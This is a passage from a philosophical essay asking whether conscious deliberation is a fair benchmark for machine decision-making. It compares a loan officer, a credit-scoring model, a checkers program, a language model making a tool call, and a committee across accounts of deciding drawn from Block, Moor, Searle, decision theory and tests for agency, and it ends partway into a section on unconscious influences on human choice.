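# Whether human-like conscious deliberation is a valid benchmark for machine decision-making

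## What is being compared, and what would the benchmark decide?

Conscious deliberation means weighing options and reasons before choosing, in a way the decider is aware of and can report. People often use it as a benchmark for machine decision-making. On this view, a program that approves loans or recommends medical treatment does not really decide, or does not deserve trust, because it does not deliberate as a person does. Whether the benchmark is valid depends partly on facts about human psychology and computer programs, and partly on what people want a benchmark for.

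A loan officer reads an application for a car loan, notices two missed payments and debts equal to half the applicant's yearly income, weighs these against the applicant's steady job, and refuses the loan. At another bank, a scoring model, which computes the probability that a borrower will default, rejects the same application within milliseconds. The applicant gets much the same letter from both banks. Few people would hesitate to say that the officer made a decision. Those who hesitate to say the same of the model usually point to the officer's thinking.

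### The popular argument

Spelled out, the reasoning behind that hesitation has two premises and a conclusion with three variants.

1. Humans decide by conscious deliberation.
2. Machines do not consciously deliberate.
3. So machines do not decide, or they decide worse than humans, or people should not allow them to decide.

The conclusion does not yet follow. Pocket calculators don't carry digits as schoolchildren do, but they still multiply well. To reach any of the three variants, the argument must also assume that conscious deliberation is necessary for deciding, for deciding well, or for deciding legitimately. That assumption is the benchmark, and together with premise 2 it yields the conclusion without premise 1. Premise 1 still matters because, if people often decide without conscious deliberation, the benchmark disqualifies them too.

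Evidence about how much human deciding is conscious therefore bears on premise 1. Premise 2 depends on what happens inside a given machine, and it has become harder to judge now that some programs write out reasoning before they answer. The first variant of the missing premise depends on what counts as a decision. The second depends on what deliberation contributes and whether results alone can show how good a decider is. The third involves moral responsibility and law. Every part of the argument also raises a question of fairness, because a critic may require something of the scoring model that nobody requires of the loan officer.

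### Three uses of one standard

Each version of the conclusion uses the benchmark to judge something different: whether a machine decides at all, how good its decisions are, or whether it may hold authority or bear responsibility. An argument that supports one use may not support the others. For example, default rates on approved loans are good evidence about the quality of lending decisions, but they don't determine who should answer to an applicant whom the bank has wrongly refused.

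Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, drew a related distinction between the ability to make decisions and the power to make them. Many people may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the constitution. Similarly, a suspended loan officer can still judge an application as well as before, but her judgement no longer binds anyone. So showing that a machine can make decisions, even good ones, does not settle whether anyone should give it the power to make them.

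### What "conscious" and "deliberation" mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* defines practical reason as the general human capacity for settling, through reflection, what one is to do. Such deliberation is practical in its subject, which is action, and in its outcome, because the reflection itself moves the person to act. Psychologists can mean something wider by deliberation. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* includes controlling, generating and justifying responses, as well as regulation. Including justification matters because a person can look for reasons when she already has her answer, whereas the benchmark concerns weighing that comes before the answer.

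"Conscious" is the more troublesome word because it covers two things, which Block (1995) separated in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or to refuse a loan to someone sitting across the desk. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Block regards the capacity for report as often the best practical guide to access consciousness, but he does not require it because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

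Block uses two examples to distinguish access from experience. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Psychologists call this blindsight. Block imagines a "superblindsighter" who can prompt himself to guess, so that the information pops into his thoughts and he can reason from it without visually experiencing the line. He would have access without experience, though apparently no such patient exists. For the reverse case, Block describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. On Block's reading, this person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

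Block criticized an argument that some philosophers and psychologists based on blindsight. They argued that because the patients lack consciousness of the line and cannot use the information in reasoning, consciousness must be what makes information usable. But the patients lack both felt experience of the line and access consciousness of it, and the missing access may explain the failure by itself. A defender of the benchmark can make the same mistake. Access consciousness is enough to describe the loan officer's ability to cite the missed payments, answer an objection and change her mind. A claim that felt experience contributes something more to her decision needs a separate argument.

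The distinction also changes what premise 2 claims. Access consciousness depends on what information does within a system, so researchers can look for it in a program by tracing where information goes and what it affects. No similar inspection would settle whether the program has experiences. Block thought it conceivable that a robot computationally identical to a person could have none, though he admitted that this idea is very controversial.

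### Fast and slow thinking

A second vocabulary comes from dual-process theory, a family of psychological theories that divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, effortful kind, often called System 1 and System 2. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) gives a standard example. One tray holds ten marbles, one of them red, and another holds a hundred, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray offers a 10% chance and the large tray 9%, yet people often choose the large tray because it has more red marbles. The usual explanation is that the intuitive answer comes first, and only people who stop to work out the proportions correct it.

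Reading the benchmark as a demand for System 2 would wrongly equate System 1 with unconscious thinking and System 2 with conscious thinking. Evans and Stanovich (2013) warn against this in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, although they defend the theory and Stanovich introduced the labels as generic terms. They now prefer "Type 1" and "Type 2" because "system" suggests exactly two systems in the brain. They define Type 2 thinking by its hypothetical thinking and its heavy use of working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while using it. Type 1 processes run autonomously and do not need working memory. Speed and consciousness are only typical correlates. A fast response need not come from Type 1 processing, and both types can have conscious and nonconscious aspects. The officer may refuse an application in seconds while fully aware of what she is doing and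 why, or brood over one for an hour under influences she could not name.

In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) go further and deny that mental processes sort into two such types. Evans and Stanovich think such critics overstate their case. The benchmark does not depend on which side is right, because neither would judge whether a choice was conscious from its speed alone.

De Neys disputes another assumption, that only deliberation can reach certain answers and intuition cannot. In early experiments that seemed to support it, people who had to answer under time pressure or while memorising something often gave fewer of the supposedly deliberate answers. Several later studies and large replications found no effect, and where an effect does appear, it is very small. In a 2019 meta-analysis that De Neys cites, limiting deliberation or favouring intuition raised the share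 of cooperative choices by 3.1% on average. If he is right, a correct answer from a person or a program is weak evidence of deliberation.

### Every decision, or only the capacity?

By late afternoon the loan officer refuses some applications at a glance. Those refusals fail the episode version of the benchmark, which requires conscious deliberation behind each decision, but they pass the capacity version if she could have stopped to deliberate had the case required it.

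The episode version is very demanding. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) puts the share of human decisions that rely on System 1 at about 95%. The paper gives no source for this figure, and System 1 is a poor proxy for "unconscious", so the figure is weak evidence. But even if people made a much smaller share of their choices without deliberation, a large part of ordinary human decisions would still fall below the standard.

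The capacity version fits the psychology better. In the model that Evans and Stanovich favour, fast processes supply a default response, and reflection may or may not intervene. But deliberating "when needed" requires someone or something to notice that a case is hard. De Neys finds the leading accounts of how people switch from intuition to deliberation conceptually flawed, so even for humans the trigger is poorly understood. For machines, Booch and colleagues suggest that deliberation could be triggered when the fast process finds no solution, the stakes are very high, or a third party will need an explanation. A bank could build something like this today by sending borderline scores to the loan officer. The bank's whole procedure would then have the capacity to deliberate, but the scoring model alone would not, so applying the capacity version requires deciding which of them is the "machine".

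### How three kinds of program produce an output

Premise 2 wrongly treats machines as one kind of thing. The scoring model is a trained classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories using a rule learned from past examples. Its developers start with records of old loans, each with facts about the borrower and whether the borrower defaulted. Training adjusts numerical weights until the model's predictions match those records as closely as possible. A simple model multiplies each fact by its weight, adds the products and a constant to get a total *z*, and converts *z* into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Many real models are far larger. In an invented example, the constant is −4 and the weights are 0.7 for the number of missed payments and 2.8 for the ratio of debt to income. The applicant with two missed payments and a ratio of 0.5 gets *z* = −4 + 1.4 + 1.4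 = −1.2, which gives a default probability of about 23%. If the bank refuses everyone above 15%, the output is a refusal. The model compares no alternatives. Training set the weights, and people at the bank set the cut-off, before this applicant applied.

A search program does compare alternatives. Moor's example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Exploring every path through a game would involve perhaps 10^40 choices of moves, too many for any computer, so the program looks only a few moves ahead and scores the positions that could result. Each score is a weighted sum of features of the game, such as particular configurations of pieces, and the program uses these scores to select a move. The weights change with experience, so after many games, some of them against itself, the program relies more on the features that have turned out to matter.

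A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, based on all the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and often then train it further by rewarding outputs that reach correct answers. Many current models write a reasoning trace, which is working text that precedes the answer. Given the loan application and the bank's policy, such a model might write that the debts are high, that the steady job counts in the applicant's favour and that the policy sets a limit on missed payments, and then answer that the bank should refuse. Each sentence of the trace becomes part of the input for what follows, so the trace can influence the answer, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached that answer.

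Booch and colleagues draw a "very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and programs built on logic, search and planning. Samuel's program works through explicit options one after another, as System 2 supposedly does, but that is no reason to think it is aware of anything. A language model with a reasoning trace fits both sides of the parallel, because it is a product of machine learning and its output reads like deliberation.

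### Turing, Weizenbaum and Moor

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing behaviour instead of inner processes. He considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often as before.

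Turing saw that the imitation game might be unfair to machines. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and so fail to imitate them, much as a person posing as a calculating machine would be given away by slow arithmetic. Turing called this objection very strong and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did succeed. Failure in the game therefore shows little, although success counts in a machine's favour. The deliberation benchmark has the same problem if it treats any departure from the human process as proof that no decision took place.

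Turing also replied to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt" and knows that it has written it. Turing answered that if only the machine itself could know whether it thinks, then nobody could know that another person thinks either. People get around this problem, he said, by the "polite convention that everyone thinks". His reply is effective against anyone who demands proof of inner experience from machines but not from people. It does not show that experience is irrelevant to decision-making, and Turing did not claim that it did. Success in his game also would not show that a machine's credit decisions are sound, or who should answer for them.

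Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people ought not to give computers judicial or psychiatric decisions, even if computers might sometimes reach correct ones. Moor replied in 1979 that a computer's competence should be investigated empirically, by examining its record of decisions and the justifications it can offer. He did not think consciousness essential to deciding, whether "deciding" means merely selecting a course of action or the whole process of finding, evaluating and selecting one. He also thought it usually unhelpful to ask whether a computer decides on the same basis as a human, because the answer depends on how the process is described. Samuel's checkers program, for example, looks a few moves ahead as a human player does, but scores positions with a polynomial, which human players don't do. This is a good reply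 to the vague demand that machines decide "as humans do". It is weaker against someone who specifies how the two must be alike, for example by requiring that a machine be aware of its reasons and able to report them.

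## What counts as a decision?

The first variant of the popular argument concludes that machines do not decide at all. Whether that follows depends on what deciding is, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about it. Their accounts are easiest to compare on a fixed set of cases:

- A thermostat switches a heater on when a room falls below 19°C and off when it passes 21°C.
- A lookup table pairs every possible input with an output. Imagine one that lists every position in checkers, each with the move that Arthur Samuel's program would make there. It would be absurdly large, but nothing in logic rules it out.
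- Samuel's program searches for each move itself, with its weights fixed.
- A language model at a bank has to say whether an applicant qualifies for a loan. It can answer straight away or call a tool, which means writing a specially formatted request that other software carries out. In this case the software fetches the applicant's credit record and adds it to the model's input.
- A credit committee of three people votes on the same loan.

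The lookup table and Samuel's program play exactly the same games, so an account that distinguishes between them must rely on something other than their play.

### Selecting, evaluating and the absent-minded driver

In Moor's narrow sense, a decision is only the selection of an option, as when someone takes a card in a card trick. On a generous reading, all five cases involve decisions in this sense. His broad sense also covers finding and evaluating the options. Moor considered the objection that computers decide only in the narrow sense, much as a tossed coin can. He replied that Samuel's checkers program, which had beaten a champion, arrived at its moves in a way that was a paradigm of decision-making. He added that the program's scoring polynomial doesn't disqualify it, because a human player could use the same method, only more slowly.

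The lookup table decides only in the narrow sense, because it compares nothing during play. Someone had to evaluate the moves when filling it in. The committee decides in the broad sense if its members discuss the options before they vote. The language model is harder to classify. It may write out reasons for and against fetching the credit record, or it may produce the request at once. If it produces the request at once, nobody can tell from the output whether the model compared the two options internally.

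Moor then argued that decisions do not have to be conscious, because people's awareness of their own decision-making ranges from full to none. He noted that people often choose food and clothes without knowing why, and that firms pay market researchers to find out. People also make complicated driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else, and may not notice that they have made any.

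The shopping example proves little, since a shopper who doesn't know that the packaging swayed her may still be aware that she is choosing. The driving example is better, although a sceptic could say that the driver was briefly aware of the lorry ahead and then forgot it. If the example stands, the driver decided without conscious deliberation, so the episode version of the benchmark fails as a definition of deciding.

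On the capacity version of the benchmark, a driver who changes lanes without thinking has still made a decision, but only because she could have deliberated about it. A passenger's question would have brought her attention back to the road, whereas a thermostat cannot deliberate at all. But "could have" is ambiguous. Suppose a child runs out and the driver has half a second to swerve left or right. She can deliberate in general, but not in that half-second. If a decision requires the ability at that moment, her swerve was not a decision. If a general ability is enough, the lane change counts as a decision because of what she can do on other occasions, even if it came about in the same way as a self-driving car's. A defender of the capacity version then has to explain why an ability that played no part in an event makes that event a decision. Moral responsibility might provide the explanation,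 but that would be a reason to hold the driver answerable, which is a different use of the benchmark.

In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle used separate terms for voluntary action and deliberate choice. He held that children and animals act voluntarily but without deliberate choice, and that the same is true of actions done on the spur of the moment. In his terms, a sudden swerve is voluntary, while a considered choice of career is deliberate. Part of the dispute about whether machines "decide" is about which of these the English word covers.

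### Forming an intention

Many philosophers of action hold that a decision is a brief mental action. On Alfred Mele's account, which Shepherd discusses in *Deciding as Intentional Action* (2014), deciding to do something is a momentary act of forming an intention to do it. Deliberation may come before the decision, but it is not part of it. In one of Shepherd's examples, there is little time to deliberate. Magic Johnson had an open shot with six seconds left in a 1987 NBA Finals game and decided not to take it. Four seconds later he took a hook shot from much closer.

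Mele also ties deciding to uncertainty about what to do. Someone who comes home and unlocks her front door intends to unlock it, but she acquired that intention without being unsure what to do. The same is probably true of the absent-minded driver, so on Mele's account Moor's best example of an unconscious decision is not a decision. This removes the counterexample but doesn't establish the episode version, because Mele's account still allows decisions without prior deliberation.

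It is also unclear whether people control their decisions. Before Johnson decided, he intended only to decide what to do. An intention to shoot can guide a shot, but an intention to decide what to do can't guide someone towards a particular option. The philosopher Galen Strawson concludes that most decisions are not actions and likens them to a rational reflex. Shepherd disagrees, arguing that people exercise control through skilled deliberation and attention. If Strawson is right, a person's decision is something her reasons bring about in her, and it is harder to say what a program lacks when its scores bring about its move.

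Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that an intention settles a question, rules out conflicting options and raises new questions about means. A person who intends to fly on Friday stops comparing dates and starts looking for a ticket. Ally's doctoral thesis, *Action, Reason and Will*, examines this planning account as an alternative to the theory that people act from a desire and a belief about how to fulfil it. Ally thinks that theory portrays an agent that is not recognisably human.

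The committee fits this account better than Samuel's program does. After the vote, the secretary records the result, staff draw up the contract and the members treat the matter as closed. The program narrows several possible moves to one each turn, but searches afresh on the next. The thermostat and the lookup table never have an open question to settle. A language model's tool call stays in the text and influences what the model writes next, so it has some of the effects that Bratman describes, though this leaves open whether anything in the model should be called an intention.

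People also select between options when they have no reason to prefer either. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking in their 1977 paper, *Picking and Choosing*. Cass Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that a person chooses when her preferences determine what she takes, and picks when she is indifferent, as shoppers often are between two tins of the same soup. The person in the card trick is picking, because she has no reasons to weigh. She is still fully conscious of taking the card, so awareness of a selection does not imply deliberation.

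Samuel's program picks when two moves have equal scores and some rule has to break the tie. If the language model instead gives a tool call a probability of 60% and a direct answer 40%, and the software samples at random from these, the same question will sometimes lead to a call and sometimes not. Because the probabilities are unequal, this is more like a weighted lottery than indifference. Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes weighted lotteries, hunches and brute desire from picking. Richard Holton's *The Act of Choice* argues that people need choice because they often cannot judge which option is best, and that choosing still differs from random picking because it frequently draws on their abilities. On that view, a selection need not be arbitrary even when a person's reasons don't settle it.

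### Does deciding require understanding?

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains the best-known argument that programs lack understanding, which deciding may require. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person matches the symbols by shape, follows the rules and passes back answers that a native speaker could have written, without understanding any of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this person does, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

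One reply is that the person is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system and still not understand. Defenders of the reply say that his head might then contain a second system whose understanding he does not share. Others proposed connecting the program to cameras and mechanical arms, so that its symbols would relate to things in the world. Searle replied that the cameras would only supply more symbols. Another suggestion was that a program might simulate each nerve cell of a Chinese speaker. Searle answered that a person could run the same simulation by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, and nobody there would understand Chinese.

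The systems reply shows a gap in Searle's Chinese room argument, though it doesn't show that any program understands anything. A whole can have abilities that its parts lack, just as a person can understand Chinese even though no single nerve cell in their brain does.

Searle's objection matters here only if deciding requires understanding. On his view, the language model's request for a credit record means something to the bank's staff but nothing to the model. Anyone who thinks a system must understand what a loan is to make a decision about one therefore has reason to say that the model does not decide. But if evaluating a move only means computing a score that determines which move is played, Samuel's program evaluates moves whether or not it understands what winning is.

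The argument also concerns understanding rather than conscious deliberation, and the absent-minded driver understands roads without deliberating consciously. Searle later connected the two in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he argued that a state is mental only if it is at least potentially conscious. This claim is closely related to the capacity version and supplies the explanation that version lacked, which is that the driver's unnoticed lane change belongs to her mental life because she could have become aware of what guided it. But the explanation depends on a contested theory of the mind, which many cognitive scientists reject because they routinely explain vision and language by processes that nobody could become aware of.

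### The intentional stance and group agents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them is a good way to predict its behavior. He called this approach the intentional stance. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares it with Turing's test because both rely on how a system behaves. The stance works well for people and complex animals, but it doesn't help predict a volcano, for which physics works better.

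A person playing against Samuel's program predicts its moves best by asking which move would help it win, so the program passes. The thermostat passes only trivially, because its wiring diagram gives the same predictions as saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Dennett accepted this and denied a sharp line between thermostats and systems that really represent the world. The lookup table is a harder case because it plays exactly like Samuel's program, so the intentional stance predicts it just as well, although the table compares nothing. Block raised this kind of objection in 1981 by imagining a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation.

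List sets three conditions for an intentional agent. It must have states that represent how things are, have states that represent how it would like things to be, and be able to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. Ally finds this belief-desire agent too thin, but the account has the advantage of applying to things other than individual people. List argues that firms, courts and states are real agents because social scientists cannot make sense of their behaviour without ascribing goals to them. If an explanation needs a property, we have provisional grounds for thinking the property is real, as with gravity. The pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, because ascribing goals to them as a group explains nothing.

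Depending on its procedure, a committee can make a decision that most of its members oppose, so "the committee decided" is not always shorthand for what its members decided. List and Philip Pettit made examples of this kind well known. Suppose the bank lends only if an applicant's income is stable and her debts are low. The first of three committee members accepts both points. The second thinks the income is stable but the debts are too high. The third thinks the debts are low but the income is unstable. Two of the three would therefore refuse the loan. But if the committee votes on each point and applies the rule, it grants the loan, because two members agree that the income is stable and two agree that the debts are low.

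List does not require phenomenal consciousness for agency of this kind. He treats conscious AI systems as a very hypothetical possibility but describes some autonomous cars, drones and medical systems as genuine decision-makers. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, questions the premise about groups. He asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals align their intentions. If only individuals make decisions, a vote by a three-member committee is a count of three individual decisions, not a decision by the committee.

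### Decision theory's answer

Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, describes the subject as the study of how agents choose and how they should choose. Its standard model has acts, states of the world that the agent is uncertain about, and outcomes that depend on both. The expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*),

where *P*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state, and the sum runs over all the states. The theory recommends an act with the highest total.

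The scoring model gave the applicant a 23% chance of default. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 3 units to the bank, a default costs it 17, and a refusal is worth 0. Lending to this applicant then has an expected utility of 0.77 × 3 − 0.23 × 17 = −1.6, so the bank should refuse. The two options have equal expected utility at a default probability of 15%, which is the bank's cut-off.

Nobody at the bank needs to have thought of the numbers 3 and 17, because such numbers can be derived from preferences alone, as Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He imagined someone who ranks every act, including many hypothetical ones, and he set conditions on the ranking. One condition is that anyone who prefers act A to act B, and B to C, must also prefer A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires that a preference between two acts depend only on the states of the world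 in which their outcomes differ. Savage proved that any ranking that meets all his conditions matches a ranking by expected utility, with only one possible set of probabilities and, apart from the choice of zero and unit, only one possible set of utilities.

This result, a representation theorem, shows that a consistent chooser behaves *as if* she maximised expected utility, but not whether she performs any such calculation. The theory can therefore be read in two ways. On the behavioural reading, probabilities and utilities only summarise preferences. In the plainest form of this reading, described in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, what an agent chooses is what it prefers. The numbers 3 and 17 then describe only where the bank sets its cut-off. On the mentalistic reading, probabilities and utilities describe real psychological states, so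 a claim about someone's utilities could be false even if it fitted all her choices.

Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers typically take the mentalistic reading and economists the behavioural one. He argues that the mentalistic reading better describes how agents choose, but that normative uses of the theory need the behavioural one. Johanna Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, sides with the economists even on ordinary explanations of choice. In her view, the mentalistic reading makes controversial claims about the mental causes of choice, so it fails to fit much unreflective decision-making and many choices that people make for reasons.

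Neither reading mentions consciousness. It plays no role in the behavioural reading. The mentalistic reading requires real beliefs and desires, but people have many beliefs they are not thinking about at any given time, and these can still affect their choices.

As a test of deciding, though, the behavioural reading is too generous in some cases and too strict in others. A thermostat's switching fits a utility function that favours temperatures around 20°C. The lookup table fits whatever function Samuel's program fits. A language model that calls the tool under one wording of a question and not under another may have no stable preferences to represent. Committees can fail too. Suppose the options are to approve, to refuse or to ask for a guarantor, and the members rank them as follows:

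- approve, guarantor, refuse
- guarantor, refuse, approve
- refuse, approve, guarantor

One majority of the committee prefers approving to asking for a guarantor, another prefers asking for a guarantor to refusing, and a third prefers refusing to approving. No utility function fits that cycle, yet few people would deny that the committee makes decisions.

### Choice machines

In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher contrasts situation-action machines, whose rules link each situation directly to an action, with choice machines, which select an action by considering what would happen if they took it. His 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* illustrates choice machines with an agent in a simulated world. If the agent moves right it will get fruit, and if it moves left it will fall off a cliff. It works out both results, prefers the fruit and moves right.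 In Drescher's view, choosing, in people as well as machines, consists of selecting actions by the desirability of their results.

In the talk, Drescher also answers the common objection that a program cannot choose because its code already determines what it will do. He replies that a computer adding up a list of numbers really does add them, even though the total is already determined. In the same way, the agent really compares the fruit with the cliff, and it avoids the cliff *because* it compared them.

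The thermostat and the lookup table are situation-action machines. Samuel's program is a choice machine within its small world, because it works out the positions that moves would lead to, including moves it never makes. The distinction separates two systems that play identically, which neither the intentional stance nor the behavioural reading can do. Committee members who ask what will happen if the borrower loses her job are choosing in Drescher's sense, but the loan officer who refuses an application at a glance may not be. Psychologists draw a similar line within human and animal behaviour. The lecture slides *dual process theory contra decision theory* describe a habitual process as one in which reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and an action, and the strength of that link determines whether the action occurs. In a goal-directed process, the action depends on a belief about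 its outcome and a desire for it.

To consider actions it does not take, a machine must be able to represent things that are not in front of it. Shepherd takes two requirements for deliberation from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. A system needs systematicity, the ability to recombine the things it represents into new thoughts, and stimulus-independence, the ability to do so without a prompt from its surroundings. He adds that deliberation must also serve a goal, because a system that recombined its representations at random would only be mind-wandering. These requirements concern what a system can do with information and do not mention experience. Samuel's program meets them only for checkers. A language model can write about what would follow from skipping the credit check, but its tool call might result either from comparing such outcomes or from a learned association between certain questions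 and certain tools. Which of these produces the call is an empirical question, and the answer may vary from one call to the next.

### Would the system change its policy?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for agency. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for acting on the available information) if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly may be the best object for blocking it, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

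"Discovering Agents" uses as its main example a mouse on the middle square of three. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up on the square it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, against 0.3 if it heads left. If the experimenters then move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials, a mouse that wants the cheese will start heading left. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose.

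The formal method turns this into a search procedure. The modeller lists the variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule by which it depends on the others. The experimenters change one mechanism at a time, hold the rest fixed and check whether any other mechanism responds. They also cut causal links to find out why it responds. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice, which indicates that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it should stop adapting altogether. A variable is a decision if its mechanism adapts for the sake of a downstream variable, and that downstream variable is a goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies both correctly under certain assumptions,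 including that agents always respond optimally to the changes.

If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a unit that cools the room, the thermostat still switches the unit on whenever the room is cold, and the room gets colder. The thermostat's rule doesn't respond to the change, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have wired it differently had they known about the cooling unit, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They reach the same conclusion about most programs that learn by reinforcement (trial and reward), because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the resulting policy generally does not.

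They do not discuss checkers, but their test applies to it. Suppose a new rule lets ordinary pieces capture backwards. If nobody enters the rule in Samuel's program and its weights stay fixed, it keeps making the same moves in the same positions and fails like the thermostat. If a programmer adds the rule to the program's legal-move generator, the search changes its choices at once, because a move that used to be safe may now lose a piece two turns later. If the program is still learning, its weights can also shift over many games. To adapt the lookup table, a programmer would have to rewrite its entries one by one. So Samuel's program passes if entering the rule counts as informing it, and fails if that counts as building a different program. This issue hardly arises for people, because one can simply tell a player the new rule.

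One can also tell a language model about a change. Its weights stay fixed during use, but if told in its input that the credit records are six months out of date, it may stop fetching them, or fetch them and discount their contents. Under one description, the model's policy hasn't changed, because the same fixed rule has received a different input. But a committee that hears that the government now insures such loans also receives a new input, and the test counts its changed vote as adaptation. Kenton and colleagues accept that what their procedure labels a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the real decision, the procedure will label the variables that decision affects as decisions instead. The procedure also assigns all decisions to one agent when several agents share the same goal. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to correct,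 but treating a committee as one agent may be correct if its members all want what is best for the bank.

When Kenton and colleagues call the mouse "aware" of a change, they mean only that information about the change can affect its policy. This is less than access consciousness, and much less than conscious deliberation. Awareness in this sense still requires more than correct behaviour in familiar circumstances. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) includes simulations of a doctor whose treatment policy adapts as diseases become more or less common. The researchers could recover how the diseases were causally related from those policy changes alone, with high accuracy even when the doctor sometimes treated patients suboptimally. A policy that adapts across many such changes therefore carries information about how the world works, whether or not the system can describe it.

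A rival test does not depend on how a system came about. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) treats a system as an agent if one can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs and its behaviour as a solution to a POMDP, a type of mathematical problem in which an agent must act without seeing the full state of its surroundings. Oddly, even a machine with no outputs can qualify, because one can consistently interpret it as acting. The policy-change test excludes such machines because it requires actions with real effects, but its results depend on whether one counts the designers as part of the system.

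The accounts give the following results on the five cases.

| What deciding requires | Thermostat | Lookup table | Checkers program | Tool call | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting an action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding and evaluating options | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if members discuss them |
| Forming an intention | No | No | Doubtful | Disputed | Yes, if groups can intend |
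| Understanding, as Searle sees it | No | No | No | No | Only its members' |
| Predictability from the intentional stance | Trivially | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preferences that fit expected utility | Trivially | As the checkers program | Roughly | If consistent | Not if majorities cycle |
| Selecting by predicted results | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| A policy that adapts to changed effects | Only with its designers | Only with its makers | If a new rule counts as information | Often, if told | Yes |

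The committee is a difficult case for anyone who thinks deciding requires consciousness, because it passes most of these tests and hardly anyone believes it has a consciousness of its own. A defender of the benchmark can reply that the committee's members are conscious and did the deliberating. But people at the bank also consciously chose the scoring model's cut-off, and engineers consciously chose the thermostat's wiring. If it is enough for conscious people to be involved somewhere in the process, the model's refusals are decisions too, made by the bank. If the deliberation has to concern the particular case, the model's refusals don't count as decisions, and neither do the approvals of a committee that passes forty applications in a single vote without reading them.

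## How much human decision-making is conscious?

The popular argument's first premise is that humans decide by conscious deliberation. Psychologists and neuroscientists have collected evidence against that premise since the 1970s, and popular accounts of their work often conclude that most human decisions are unconscious. This conclusion conflates three claims about what a person is unaware of when deciding. The loan officer might be unaware that she is deciding, because she has already settled on a refusal while she believes she is still reading. She might know that she is deciding but be unaware of something that influenced her, such as the applicant's accent. Or she might know every fact that influenced her but not how those facts led her to refuse, perhaps because she gives missed payments far more weight than she thinks.

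None of these claims implies the others. An officer swayed by an accent may still have consciously compared the applicant's income with his debts. Only being unaware of making a decision would show that no conscious deliberation took place, and that claim has the least direct evidence.

### Influences people do not report

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little insight into the causes of their own behaviour. In their best-known demonstration, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, almost everyone said it had not.

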